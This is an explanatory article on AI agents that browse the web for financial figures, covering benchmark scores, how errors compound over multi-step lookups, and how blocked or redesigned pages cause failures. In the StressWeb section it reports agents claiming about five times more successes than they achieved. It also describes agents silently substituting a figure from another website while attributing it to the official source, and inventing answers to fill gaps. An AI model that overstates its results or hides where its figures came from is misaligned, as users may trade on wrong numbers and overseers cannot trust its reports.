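# AI agents that browse the web for financial information and act on it: reliability, sources and human oversight

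## What a financial browsing agent does and how it is tested

A browsing agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that decides by itself which searches to run, which web pages to open and when to stop. In finance, people give these agents much of a junior analyst's work, such as finding a company's latest revenue, comparing it with a forecast and summarising what its managers told investors. Some brokers now also let agents place orders, so an agent can trade on a figure it found on a web page.

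Older software does parts of what a financial browsing agent does. A chatbot that answers only from its training data cannot report the quarterly results a company published last week. A scraping script fetches live pages, but a programmer has fixed in advance which address it opens and where on the page the number is. If the site's owner rearranges the page, the script stops working or copies whatever is now in the old place. Conventional trading algorithms apply coded rules to a feed of prices and other labelled data, often within fractions of a second, and most never open a web page.

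A browsing agent does not follow a fixed path, so two runs on the same question can open different pages and take a different number of steps. This flexibility lets it handle questions nobody wrote a script for, but it also means that one correct run is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

### The loop of search, reading and calculation

The model produces only text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out its requests. Each request to something outside the model, such as a search, a page fetch or a calculation, is a tool call. The harness runs the call, adds the result to a transcript and returns the transcript to the model, which writes its next request.

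The agent usually begins by planning which figures it needs to answer the question. It searches for the first one, chooses a result, opens the page and extracts the passage or table cell that holds the figure. Once it has all the figures, it calculates the result, ideally with a calculator tool, because language models make mistakes in long arithmetic. Finally, it summarises the result in an answer or, if the user has allowed it to act, fills in a form or sends an order. The order of these steps can vary, and the agent returns to its plan if a search finds nothing useful.

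Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for reasoning and acting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result, and reasons again before the next call. It might write that it has figures for three of four quarters and that the last is probably in the January earnings release, and then search for that release. The tool results can correct facts the model has recalled wrongly, and the written reasoning gives it a place to keep track of what is still missing.

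The number of turns varies widely between models. *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, gives every model the same six tools: a search of US company filings, a web search, a page downloader, a way to query the downloaded text, a calculator and a price history. On one question, which required valuing a company from its projected cash flows, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns. It pulled the market data, fetched two filings, extracted the inputs and ran its calculations in parallel batches. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, took 34 turns and used 27 of them for single calculator operations. Its figures were close to the expected ones, but too far off to earn most of the marks.

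Agents can also get data without reading a web page. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, sets a common format for connecting a model to outside services. A data provider runs a server that lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The harness fetches the list, shows it to the model, and passes the model's calls to the server in the standard format. With this format, ten agents and twenty data services need thirty connectors, one each, instead of up to 200. A financial data server might take a ticker symbol and a quarter and return a labelled revenue figure. The provider could still supply a wrong figure, or the model could choose the wrong tool or inputs and get a different figure from the one the user meant.

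### One question worked through

In one *FinFIRST* task (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), agents must calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue that year. They have to use data available as of 30 June 2026 and give the answer to two decimal places. Meta's revenue comes from its own disclosures, and the US total comes from the Internet Advertising Revenue Report by the IAB, a trade body for online advertising, and the accounting firm PwC.

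Meta's four quarterly figures, in billions of dollars, were 18.259, 20.045, 21.331 and 25.643, which add up to 85.278. The IAB/PwC report puts the market at 117.70, so the answer is 85.278 / 117.70 = 72.45%. The arithmetic is simple, but an agent can make a mistake at every step.

| Step | What the agent should do | A possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Look for four quarters and one market total | Use the three quarters that have their own quarterly filing and forget the fourth | 50.67% |
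| Search | Find the report on 2025 | Pick the previous year's edition | Market total for the wrong year |
| Open | Read Meta's own disclosure | Fall back on a news article when the page fails to load | Rounded or second-hand figures |
| Extract | Take advertising revenue for the US and Canada | Take total revenue, or the worldwide figure | Percentage too high |
| Calculate | Add the exact figures, then divide | Round each quarter to one decimal first | 72.39% |
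| Calculate | Put both figures in the same unit | Divide millions by billions | A ratio of about 725 |
| Summarise | Describe the ratio as the question does | Call it Meta's share of the US market | Right number, false sentence |

Confusing millions with billions is the least dangerous of these errors because readers would probably notice it, but a wrong answer of 50.67% looks reasonable to a reader who does not know the right one.

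The last row is easy to miss. Meta's figure includes Canadian revenue and the market total does not, so 72.45% overstates Meta's share of the US market. The question is worded carefully to allow for this, but a summary for a busy investor may well leave it out.

Wang and colleagues give 20 of 100 points for identifying the two sources, 50 for extracting the five figures, and 30 for the sum, the division and the final answer. An agent that identifies both sources and extracts all five figures but adds them incorrectly can score 70 points with a wrong result.

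### Sources, and what has to match

The primary source of a figure is the body that issues it. A listed US company usually issues its figures in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, which publishes them in its EDGAR database. Exchanges issue prices, central banks issue policy rates, and statistics offices issue inflation and employment figures. Aggregators republish these figures, sometimes late or under a different definition. News media report some of them, often rounded. The experts behind the Meta question ranked statutory, official and first-party sources highest, and accepted established secondary sources where an agent could corroborate them.

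An agent researching investments needs more than company filings. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) traced 11,543 marking criteria for investment research to the kind of source each one needs. SEC filings accounted for 39% of the criteria overall and 59% for tasks that involved extracting financial data. For questions about company earnings and events, 68% of the criteria relied on material such as call transcripts and earnings releases. Screening the market for investment ideas required a mix of price data, news and regulatory records, with no single source dominating.

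A financial figure answers a question only if the entity, period, unit and definition all match. A subsidiary's revenue can't stand in for the group's, and a fiscal year doesn't always end in December. The definition can cause errors even when everything else is right. For example, one Vals AI question is about whether Centene, a US health insurer, owed its customers a rebate. US rules require health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85% of premium income on medical care, depending on the type of plan, and to pay money back if they spend less.

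In 2020 Centene had medical costs of 86.264 billion dollars. Divided by premium revenue of 100.055 billion, that is 86.22%, just above the higher threshold. Divided by premium and service revenue together, 103.8 billion, it is 83.11%, which is below. Both denominators are genuine figures from the same company for the same year. An agent that picks the second one has misread nothing, and would still tell its user that Centene as a whole missed the 85% minimum when it did not. (Regulators in fact apply the rule plan by plan, so even the correct company-wide ratio settles only the question that the test put.)

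### How the tests mark an answer

Test makers mark an agent's answer to each question against a reference answer. One simple question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), the predecessor of the test described above, is how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. A finance expert added up the monthly purchases in the two annual reports and got 5,477,608 and 1,165,827, a fall of 79%. An agent answered 78.72%, which a program that compares characters would mark wrong although it rounds to 79%.

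For this reason most such tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge can accept a different rounding or a different order of points, but it also makes errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that its overall grade can shift with the choice of judge model, the wording of its instructions, the order in which it sees the answers, and their style and length. A developer also learns little from a single grade about what the answer lacked. Zhang and colleagues therefore break each question into yes-or-no criteria, about 52 per question on average, and take the majority verdict of three judges.

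In version 1.1, Vals AI had GPT-5.2 evaluate each answer three times and used the most frequent verdict. Version 2 uses a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is an improvement because repeated runs of one model average out random errors but not the model's biases. However, all three judges come from companies whose models compete on the leaderboard. Results call for even more caution when the test maker also competes. Samaya AI, which built *FrontierFinance*, ranks its own system first at 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%, though it has published the questions and marking code so that others can check the results.

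The harder problem is that correct answers change over time. The answer to "What was revenue in the latest quarter?" changes four times a year, so a fixed reference answer goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. A test maker can ask only questions whose answers never change, but this excludes much of what investors want to know. The test maker can instead freeze a collection of documents, but it will be far smaller than the web and unlike the conditions in which people use agents. The third option is to attach a date to each question and have the agent answer as if on that day. *FrontierFinance* does this, and version 1.1 of Finance Agent did something similar by telling models to treat 7 April 2025 as today.

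Instructing an agent to answer as of a given date does not remove later pages from the open web, so the agent may find a newer filing and return a figure published after the reference answer was written. With old public questions, a model may have seen the answers in training, so Vals AI keeps the 450 questions behind its published scores private. Existing tests mostly leave out the ordinary case, in which a user asks about that morning's events and nobody has yet written down the correct answer.

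### Scores on general browsing and on finance

The best agents now score close to the maximum on general browsing tests. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* collects scores that developers have published in papers and blog posts. Steel.dev sells browser infrastructure for agents, so it has an interest in the field's success. In mid-November 2026, its top entry on WebVoyager was a system called browser-control, running Claude Fable 5, with 99.19%. WebVoyager has 643 tasks, such as searching, form filling and shopping, on 15 live websites. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to verify. GPT-5.6 Sol led that test with 92.2% in its Ultra setting, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 91.5% and Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights, with 91.2%.

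The top scores are too close to rank reliably, because with 1,266 questions a score near 92% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points either way. The setting also matters. Among single-agent results, Steel.dev lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. This is consistent with the claim in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model is state of the art in browsing, though its lead is less than a point. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 and measured 89.0% with its best search configuration. Such scores depend on the model, its search tool and the number of turns it is allowed.

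Finance Agent results are much lower. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 of Vals AI's test with 65.40%, averaging $4.38 and 16 minutes per question. The models at the top of BrowseComp scored lower, with GPT-6 Astra at 53.54%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.76% and Kimi K3 at 53.11%. Claude Opus 5 reached 58.63%. Skill at finding an obscure fact is evidently not enough to complete an analyst's task.

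BrowseComp and Finance Agent v2 are marked differently, so the gap of more than 30 points between them does not measure how much worse agents are at finance. Each BrowseComp question requires one short answer. Each Finance Agent v2 question has several weighted checks, some of which the makers call dealbreakers. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, while one that passes every dealbreaker but misses lesser points earns partial credit. The strict pass rate, the share of tasks in which an answer meets every requirement, is lower again. The best agent gives a complete answer to only about half the questions. Vals AI reports its strict pass rate as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, without explaining the difference.

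The best scores also varied widely by category. They were 84.8% for comparing a company's earnings with guidance and expectations, 81.8% for extracting and calculating reported figures, 60.5% for reconciling official accounting figures with a company's adjusted ones, 52.0% for comparing valuations across companies and 34.5% for building financial models. Most of the shortfall is thus in work that comes after the agent has found its pages. These results are again for questions about filings, with suitable tools available. On ClawBench, which has agents make purchases, book appointments and submit job applications on 144 live platforms, the best score in Steel.dev's collection was 33.3%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is an older model, and newer ones may do considerably better, but reading the web and acting on it are clearly separate skills.

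Progress over time is easy to misjudge from headlines because the test keeps changing. OpenAI's o3 led the first version in 2025 with 48.3%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By 4 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on version 1.1. Eight days later, according to Vals AI's *News* (2026), the company released version 2, with harder questions and tighter numerical tolerances. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 51.51% on that version. Comparing its 64.37% in May with Gemini 4 Argon's 65.40% on version 2 in October would therefore understate agents' progress. On version 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scores 42.98%, more than 22 points below Gemini 4 Argon.

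Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2. The newest results, as of 25 November 2026, are in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), a combined ranking for finance, coding, law and tax. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to lead the Finance Agent component with 69.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 67.7%. The table does not label its two finance columns, so both figures depend on the assumption that the columns follow the order of the index's published formula.

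## How errors build up over several steps

To answer some financial questions, an agent must search in a fixed order. Suppose a user asks which of three drinks companies had the highest revenue last quarter, and what its share price was on the day it published those results. The agent must first identify the company, then find the publication date, and then look up the price. Each step is a hop, a retrieval step whose answer the agent needs to pose the next question. The Meta question above has several inputs but no hops, because an agent can look up the four quarters and the market total in any order.

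Accuracy per step is the probability that an agent gets a step right when all the steps before it were right. Accuracy of the whole chain is the probability that the final answer is right. An agent can have high accuracy per step and still often get the final answer wrong.

### A simple formula and its assumptions

If each of k steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^k. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would answer about 53% (0.9^6) of six-step questions correctly.

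| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 79% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even with a 99% success rate per step, an agent's chance of completing a task falls below one half at 69 steps. To answer 90% of six-hop questions correctly, an agent would need about 98.3% accuracy per hop.

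The same formula can be written as (1 − ε)^k, where ε = 1 − p is the error rate per step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is at most e^(−εk). The two are almost equal for small error rates, so the chance of success depends mainly on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the error rate therefore lets an agent take about twice as many steps with the same chance of success.

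The formula assumes that steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at another. It also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, so a single wrong step always spoils the answer. Using one value of p treats every step as equally hard. Real agents don't meet any of these conditions, so *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

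### What FinHopper measured

*FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of chain length on financial questions. The test, published in October, has 200 questions about stocks, funds and economic statistics, mostly from the Chinese market. Half need one or two hops, and 21 need six. The researchers built each chain by generating and checking single questions, then replacing the name or date in each new question with a reference to the previous answer. Sixteen financial experts confirmed every intermediate answer through public search engines.

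The researchers then ran 20 model configurations from late 2025, most of them the same models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Each agent could use up to 42 rounds of reasoning and tool calls. Twenty human experts answered under the same conditions. The paper describes these conditions as public search only, but the sample transcripts in its appendix show calls to financial database tools. The scores may therefore not fully reflect how hard it is to read real web pages.

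Without tools, no configuration scored above 8.1%. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode had the best average of the configurations, 67.3%, compared with 81.7% for the experts. It took 31 seconds per question and the experts took 324, but its scores fell more steeply than theirs as the chains got longer. The table compares the scores with p^k, where p is each group's one-hop score. The "with credit" columns add the partial credit explained below.

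| Hops | Experts | p^k | With credit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | p^k | With credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 72.5 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 70.2 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 43.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 73.4 | 79.6 | 54.1 | 35.5 | 48.4 |
| 6 | 64.4 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 42.5 |

At six hops, the simple formula looks accurate. It gives about 29% (0.813^6) for Claude, which scored 31.1%, and about 69% (0.94^6) for the experts, who scored 64.4%.

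This match is partly luck, because the scores include partial credit. A wrong final answer still earns up to half a point, depending on how many intermediate answers were right. One-hop questions have no intermediate answers and so earn no partial credit, while the scores for longer questions overstate how often the agent fully succeeded. At six hops, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 9.3, of which 8.3 points were partial credit.

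The "with credit" columns use the formula's assumptions but add the credit an agent would earn for correct answers before its first error. On this fairer comparison, Claude scored higher than expected at three to five hops but about 11 points lower than expected at six. The experts scored lower than expected from two hops onwards.

One likely reason is that the hops in long questions are harder. Questions with five or six hops contain 2.7 times as many companies, funds and other entities as those with one or two, and 2.9 times as many dates. Accuracy on one-hop questions would then overestimate p. There are also only 21 six-hop questions, so each score at that length has a sampling error of up to about ten points, and Claude's shortfall there is not conclusive on its own.

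Other agents were much further from the formula. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking had the highest one-hop score, 88.5, but scored 8.0 at six hops, where the formula with credit gives 59. A buyer who chose an agent by its accuracy on single lookups would have picked one of the worst for long chains. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 67.2 at one hop, but its 38.0 at six hops was the best of any agent and above the 22 that the formula gives.

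### How one wrong answer redirects the search

In ordinary web research, a roughly right answer often still leads to a useful page. But in a financial task with several steps, getting the company or date wrong makes the agent look up the wrong thing in the next step. That search still succeeds, because every listed company has a listing date and every trading day has closing prices, so the agent gets no error message.

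One question in Wu and colleagues' grading instructions shows how errors can build up. It asks which of three companies had a quarterly net profit above 10 million yuan and an income tax expense below 100,000 yuan, when that company was listed, and which of two funds met certain return conditions on that day. Suppose an agent checks the profits but overlooks the tax condition. Two companies then qualify, and the agent picks the wrong one.

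| Hop | Correct chain | Chain after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Guqi Cashmere: profit 40.64 million yuan, no income tax | Zhongda Leader: profit 13.34 million yuan, but income tax of 369,300 yuan |
| Listing date | 29 May 2025 | The day Zhongda Leader was listed |
| Fund with a one-year return above 10% and a negative three-month return | Harvest's index fund: 12.66% and −9.01% | Whichever fund meets the conditions on the wrong day |

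Zhongda Leader's profit and listing date are both real, and a reader who opened the pages would find them there. If neither fund meets the conditions on the wrong day, or if there is no fund data for that day, that is a sign of an error. But if one fund meets the conditions, the answer looks complete.

The agent could also name the right fund by chance, since there are only two. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps behind it were correct. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) also reports correct final answers with flawed intermediate reasoning on general multi-hop questions.

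Some errors do no damage. In one two-hop run that Wu and colleagues present as a success, the agent had to find which of five companies had the highest operating cash flow and when that company published its 2023 annual report. A tool first returned the report for the wrong year, but the agent noticed, changed the date range and searched again. In its final answer, it also misplaced a decimal point, turning another company's cash flow of −137.6 million yuan into −13.8 million, but the ranking stayed the same. The agent gave 22 April 2025 as the publication date of the 2023 report and did not question it, although it had written in its plan that the company released the report in 2024.

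Wu and colleagues also sampled a fifth of the failed runs at each difficulty level and recorded the first major error in each:

- **Planning (38%).** The agent put the subtasks in an order that could not work, or repeated a useless search without changing its plan.
- **Tool misuse (31%).** It chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong inputs, for example by asking a share price tool for a company's listing date.
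- **Propagated hallucination (17%).** It filled a gap with an invented answer and built the later hops on it.
- **Extraction (14%).** It took the wrong fact from a result that contained irrelevant material.

Misreading a result was the least common way for these failures to start. Most of the agents had already gone wrong in deciding what to look for or where to look, so a model that reads tables better would prevent only a small share of the failures.

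### Errors that cluster

Errors can also cluster in a minority of tasks. In the FinFIRST test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 met 87.59% of the marking criteria and met every criterion in 69.11% of tasks. If errors were independent, with about 5.7 criteria per task, it would have met every criterion in roughly 47% of tasks.

Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step on half of its questions and 80% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 89.5%, so the formula gives a success rate of 51% over six steps. But the agent would complete 94% of the easy questions and 26% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. An investor who mostly asks about obscure companies could get a success rate far below 60%.

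Such mixtures also make it hard to tell whether agents become more or less reliable during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its risk of failing at the next moment if it has not failed yet, might stay roughly constant. This is the continuous version of p^k. He later argued instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes that reading. If tasks vary in difficulty, agents fail early at the hard ones and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations.

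One failure can also make the next more likely. According to figures collected in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits to computer code, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may again explain part of this difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls it self-conditioning when a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Its researchers read annotated runs by hand and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled this, though they caution that judging single steps is subjective.

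Two larger experiments had opposing results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, and for most models the drop from short to medium tasks alone was larger than the formula gives. The researchers attribute this to agents persisting in an early mistake.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments of work with online services. By the formula, it should complete about 35% of sequences of 20 segments, but it completed 72.7%. Some of this gap comes from the marking, which covered the last segment and only those earlier checks that later work depended on. The rest probably comes from clustering, since a model that handles a system's early segments tends to handle the later ones too.

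### Results for newer models

The agents in FinHopper were about a year old by the end of 2026, and newer agents' scores seem to fall less on complex tasks. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 230 real user requests. In results published in November 2026, the average quality score fell from 89.44 out of 100 for direct retrieval to 79.18 for the most complex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 91.46 to 85.29, and Claude Opus 5.5's score, in Anthropic's own harness, fell from 91.77 to 79.80.

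The share of responses containing a hallucinated claim also rose, from 12.2% to 19.6%. Zhou and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's record supports it and outside evidence refutes it, so these figures leave out errors that the agent copied from a bad source.

This decline is much less steep than the one in FinHopper, but the two are not comparable. The complexity levels in AgenticFinBench reflect how much synthesis and judgement a request needs, so a high-level request may not need many hops. The scores also give partial credit, and only ten requests are at the easiest level. In FinFIRST, the average strict pass rate over 15 configurations fell from 60.55% on easy tasks to 47.71% on hard ones. Six recent models with web search, including GPT-6 Astra, missed between 23% and 29% of the questions in *LiveSearch* (2026). None of these results is broken down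 by number of hops, so they do not show whether the newest agents still collapse at five or six.

### What reduces the build-up

Catching errors early makes long chains of steps much more reliable. If an agent with 90% accuracy per step finds and repairs half of its wrong steps before moving on, its effective accuracy per step rises to 95% and its chance of completing six steps correctly rises from 53% to 74%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a more detailed calculation, in which a run can be sound, contaminated by an error or failed. In that calculation, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers from it. The parameters are illustrative, so the result suggests where to put effort but does not measure any real agent.

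Checking intermediate answers has the best experimental evidence behind it. In *SAFE* (2026), a separate language model compares each step with the evidence before the first model may continue. Average accuracy on general multi-hop questions was 8.8 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. When the models checked their own work, however, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, and one model, Qwen2.5-14B, lost more than five points. Asking an agent whether it is sure therefore cannot replace an outside check. The questions were not financial, and the gain may differ for an agent that must find its own evidence on the web.

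Checkers also have weaknesses. *StepGap* (2026) found that when a language model alone judged single steps, its labels became almost uniform and so carried little information. Combining it with a model that judges whether one text follows from another gave better results. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were worse at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs. This is a reason to check after every hop, while the record is short and the agent has not yet built on the answer.

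Checking a result helps only if the agent acts on a failure. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a design in which one agent divides up the task, a second searches and a third verifies the result of each subtask. If verification fails, the system revises that step and runs it again. The developers used the corrected runs as training examples, so the design is better evidence of how replanning can work than of how much it improves results.

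FinHopper offers indirect evidence that replanning helps. Thinking mode raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 1.7 points at one hop and 5.5 points at six. Wu and colleagues credit better planning and a greater tendency to revise the search when results conflict. But thinking mode also changes much else about how a model works, and the gain at six hops, measured on 21 questions, is within sampling error.

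Recomputing results in code removes arithmetic errors. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a test on company data, GPT-6 Astra gave 24 correct answers to questions that required computation when its harness let it run code, and 8 in another harness. All 15 configurations in FinFIRST could run Python, but each still scored 5 to 22 points lower on calculation and the final answer than on retrieval. Some of that gap comes from errors in earlier steps, because a correct calculation on a wrong input still gives a wrong answer.

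*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with three models from late 2026. The harness did the calculations, and the models had to find the inputs in a fixed collection of company filings. Between 95% and 99% of the numerical claims had the right digits and correct arithmetic. Most claims that failed did so because the number belonged to something other than what the claim described.

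GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. The filing contains that figure, but it covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about group totals, about 91% of claims passed the check on digits and arithmetic, but fewer than half referred to the right holder, quantity, period and unit. Code that multiplied the 256 shares by the share price would give a precise value for the wrong holding, so a check between steps has to cover whose figure it is and what it measures, as well as the number.

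## Reaching and reading the page: changing sites, blocked access and databases

An agent on the open web can fail to get the right figure in three ways, and the user often cannot tell them apart. For example, a user might ask for the average price of regular gasoline in California in the week of 24 March 2025, as reported by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. The right answer is $4.418 a gallon.

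In a navigation failure, the agent reaches the wrong page, perhaps the national table instead of the Californian one. In an extraction failure, the agent misreads the right page, perhaps by taking the row for the week before. In a silent substitution, the EIA's site blocks the agent, and the agent takes a price from a motoring website without saying so. In all three cases, the user receives a believable price attributed to the EIA.

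Substituting the price is a failure even if the price is correct, because the motoring website may use a different survey or day, and the user has no reason to check.

### How a page can defeat an agent

When a program requests a page, the web server sends back a status code along with the text. Code 200 means that the request succeeded, 403 that the server refuses it, 404 that the page does not exist, and 429 that the program has sent too many requests. A response with code 200 can still lack the page's main content, because many sites first send an almost empty frame and then use a script to load the table or article in the visitor's browser. A tool that downloads the text without running the script gets only the menus and the footer.

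In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) measured how often pages that return code 200, which signals success, lack their main content. The study sent a plain downloader and an automated browser to the same pages over three days in October. The downloader, which obeyed sites' rules for automated visitors, received code 200 for 60.2% of 7,293 pages, but automatic labels marked 20.9% of those replies as missing the main content. It therefore obtained the content of slightly less than half the pages, and of about 51% of those on the 10,000 most popular sites. A review of 300 replies suggests that the labels flagged somewhat too many pages as unusable. Two thirds of the pages were sources cited in a collection of expert-checked answers, and none of the samples was specific to finance.

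Servers openly refused the downloader on 21.5% of pages, a failure an agent can at least detect. Failures are more dangerous when the server replies with code 200, which normally means success. Some of these replies contained a bot check or a notice that the site was not available in that region. Of the sites that replied to a made-up address, about 13% sent code 200, sometimes with their homepage or a list of articles. An agent that follows an outdated link to a results announcement could therefore land on the company's current homepage and mistake this quarter's figures for last year's.

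Pages can also arrive with parts missing, and on a financial page the missing part may be the table. Where both programs obtained the main content, the downloader usually kept nearly all of it, but it lost more than a tenth of the sentences and numbers on 17.3% of pages.

Opening every page in a real browser solves much of this, but the median page took 19.7 seconds instead of 1.6, and the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages the downloader had read successfully. A faster remedy is to test each reply before the agent reads it. Zhang combined three simple checks: whether the text is suspiciously short, whether it resembles the site's reply to a made-up address, and whether the server redirected the request to the homepage. Together they caught 86% of the unusable replies in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones.

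Other obstacles appear only after the page has loaded:

- A chart may contain no text for its data points, so the agent has to estimate a value from a picture or move the pointer over the right spot.
- A date picker usually starts at the most recent date. If it ignores what the agent typed, the page still displays a genuine figure, but for the wrong day.
- A long PDF table can lose its columns when software converts it to text, and the note that the figures are in thousands may be several pages away.
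- CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), logins and rate limits can stop an agent halfway through a task.

### Why a script stops and an agent carries on

When a website redesign breaks a fixed script, the script usually returns an error or an empty cell, and somebody repairs it. The script may also copy the wrong number, but unlike an agent, it can't choose to search elsewhere. That ability helps when the agent finds the table under its new heading, but the agent may instead use a less suitable page and write an equally fluent answer from it.

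In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much changes to a site reduce an agent's performance. They built ten websites with 149 tasks, such as searching, filling in forms and changing records, then changed one aspect of the sites at a time but kept the tasks the same. Eight models, most of them from 2025, attempted every version. The scores are the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agents passed.

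| Version of the site | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 54% |
| Page code contains hidden decoys and split-up text | 49.8% |
| Clicks and typing sometimes fail | 46.1% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26.2% |

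Computer science students passed every checkpoint on every version. The agents' scores fell by about eight points on average when the layout changed, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by more than 13. The agents did much worse when a familiar control worked in an unfamiliar way, such as requiring a double click. Few real sites require that, but statistics portals have many unusual menus and filters, so this result may be more relevant to financial research than the layout result.

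The agents were also poor at noticing when they had failed. On one altered version, they reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved, whereas a script that cannot press a button does not report success.

### Scores on economic and statistical sites

The gasoline question comes from *EconWebArena* (Liu and Quan, 2025), a test with 360 tasks on 82 websites, including those of central banks, statistics offices and exchanges. Each answer is a single number, and an agent passes only if it gives exactly that number and a web address on the required site. The address requirement catches many cases where an agent uses another site, but an agent could still read the number elsewhere and give the official address.

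In late May 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 46.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 38.6%. Liu and Quan themselves scored 93.3% on tasks they had not seen before. The models are now old, so the reasons for their failures are more useful than the scores. The two researchers sorted 64 failures by o4-mini by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the site blocks the agent or does not load | 25.0% | |
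| Extraction: wrong value, or none, from the right page | 25.0% | FRED |
| Navigation: right page or section not found | 23.4% | New York Stock Exchange |
| Visual: chart or diagram misread | 14.1% | EIA |
| Interaction: menu or input field not operated correctly | 12.5% | World Trade Organization |

An agent had to look up M2, a measure of the US money supply, for 1 February 2025 in FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It found the right page almost at once and switched to the table view by step 6. At step 19 it was still scrolling to look for the date, and it never extracted the value.

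The agent had to use the New York Stock Exchange's website to find the trading volume for 14 March 2025 on Consolidated Tape A, the combined record of trades in shares listed on the exchange. It opened the market reports section at step 7, went through menus and search pages, and was back in the same section at step 28, but it never reached the report containing the figure.

In the EIA task, the agent had to find the price of West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark crude oil, on 10 March 2025. It tried several views of the page and the EIA's data interface, but could not read the value correctly from either the chart or a table. On the World Trade Organization's statistics portal, it had to find the value of Egypt's goods exports in 2024, but repeatedly failed to tick the right indicator in the nested menus.

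An agent that keeps repeating the same steps is easy to spot. It is more dangerous when an agent takes a number from the cell next to the right one in a dense table and ends its search, because that error is harder to notice.

How the harness presents a page also affects how well agents do. Agents in this test normally saw a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. When Liu and Quan replaced the outline with the page's raw code, o4-mini's score fell from 46.9% to 36.7%. When they removed the screenshot instead, it fell only to 44.7%, although the charts on these sites would be hard to read without one.

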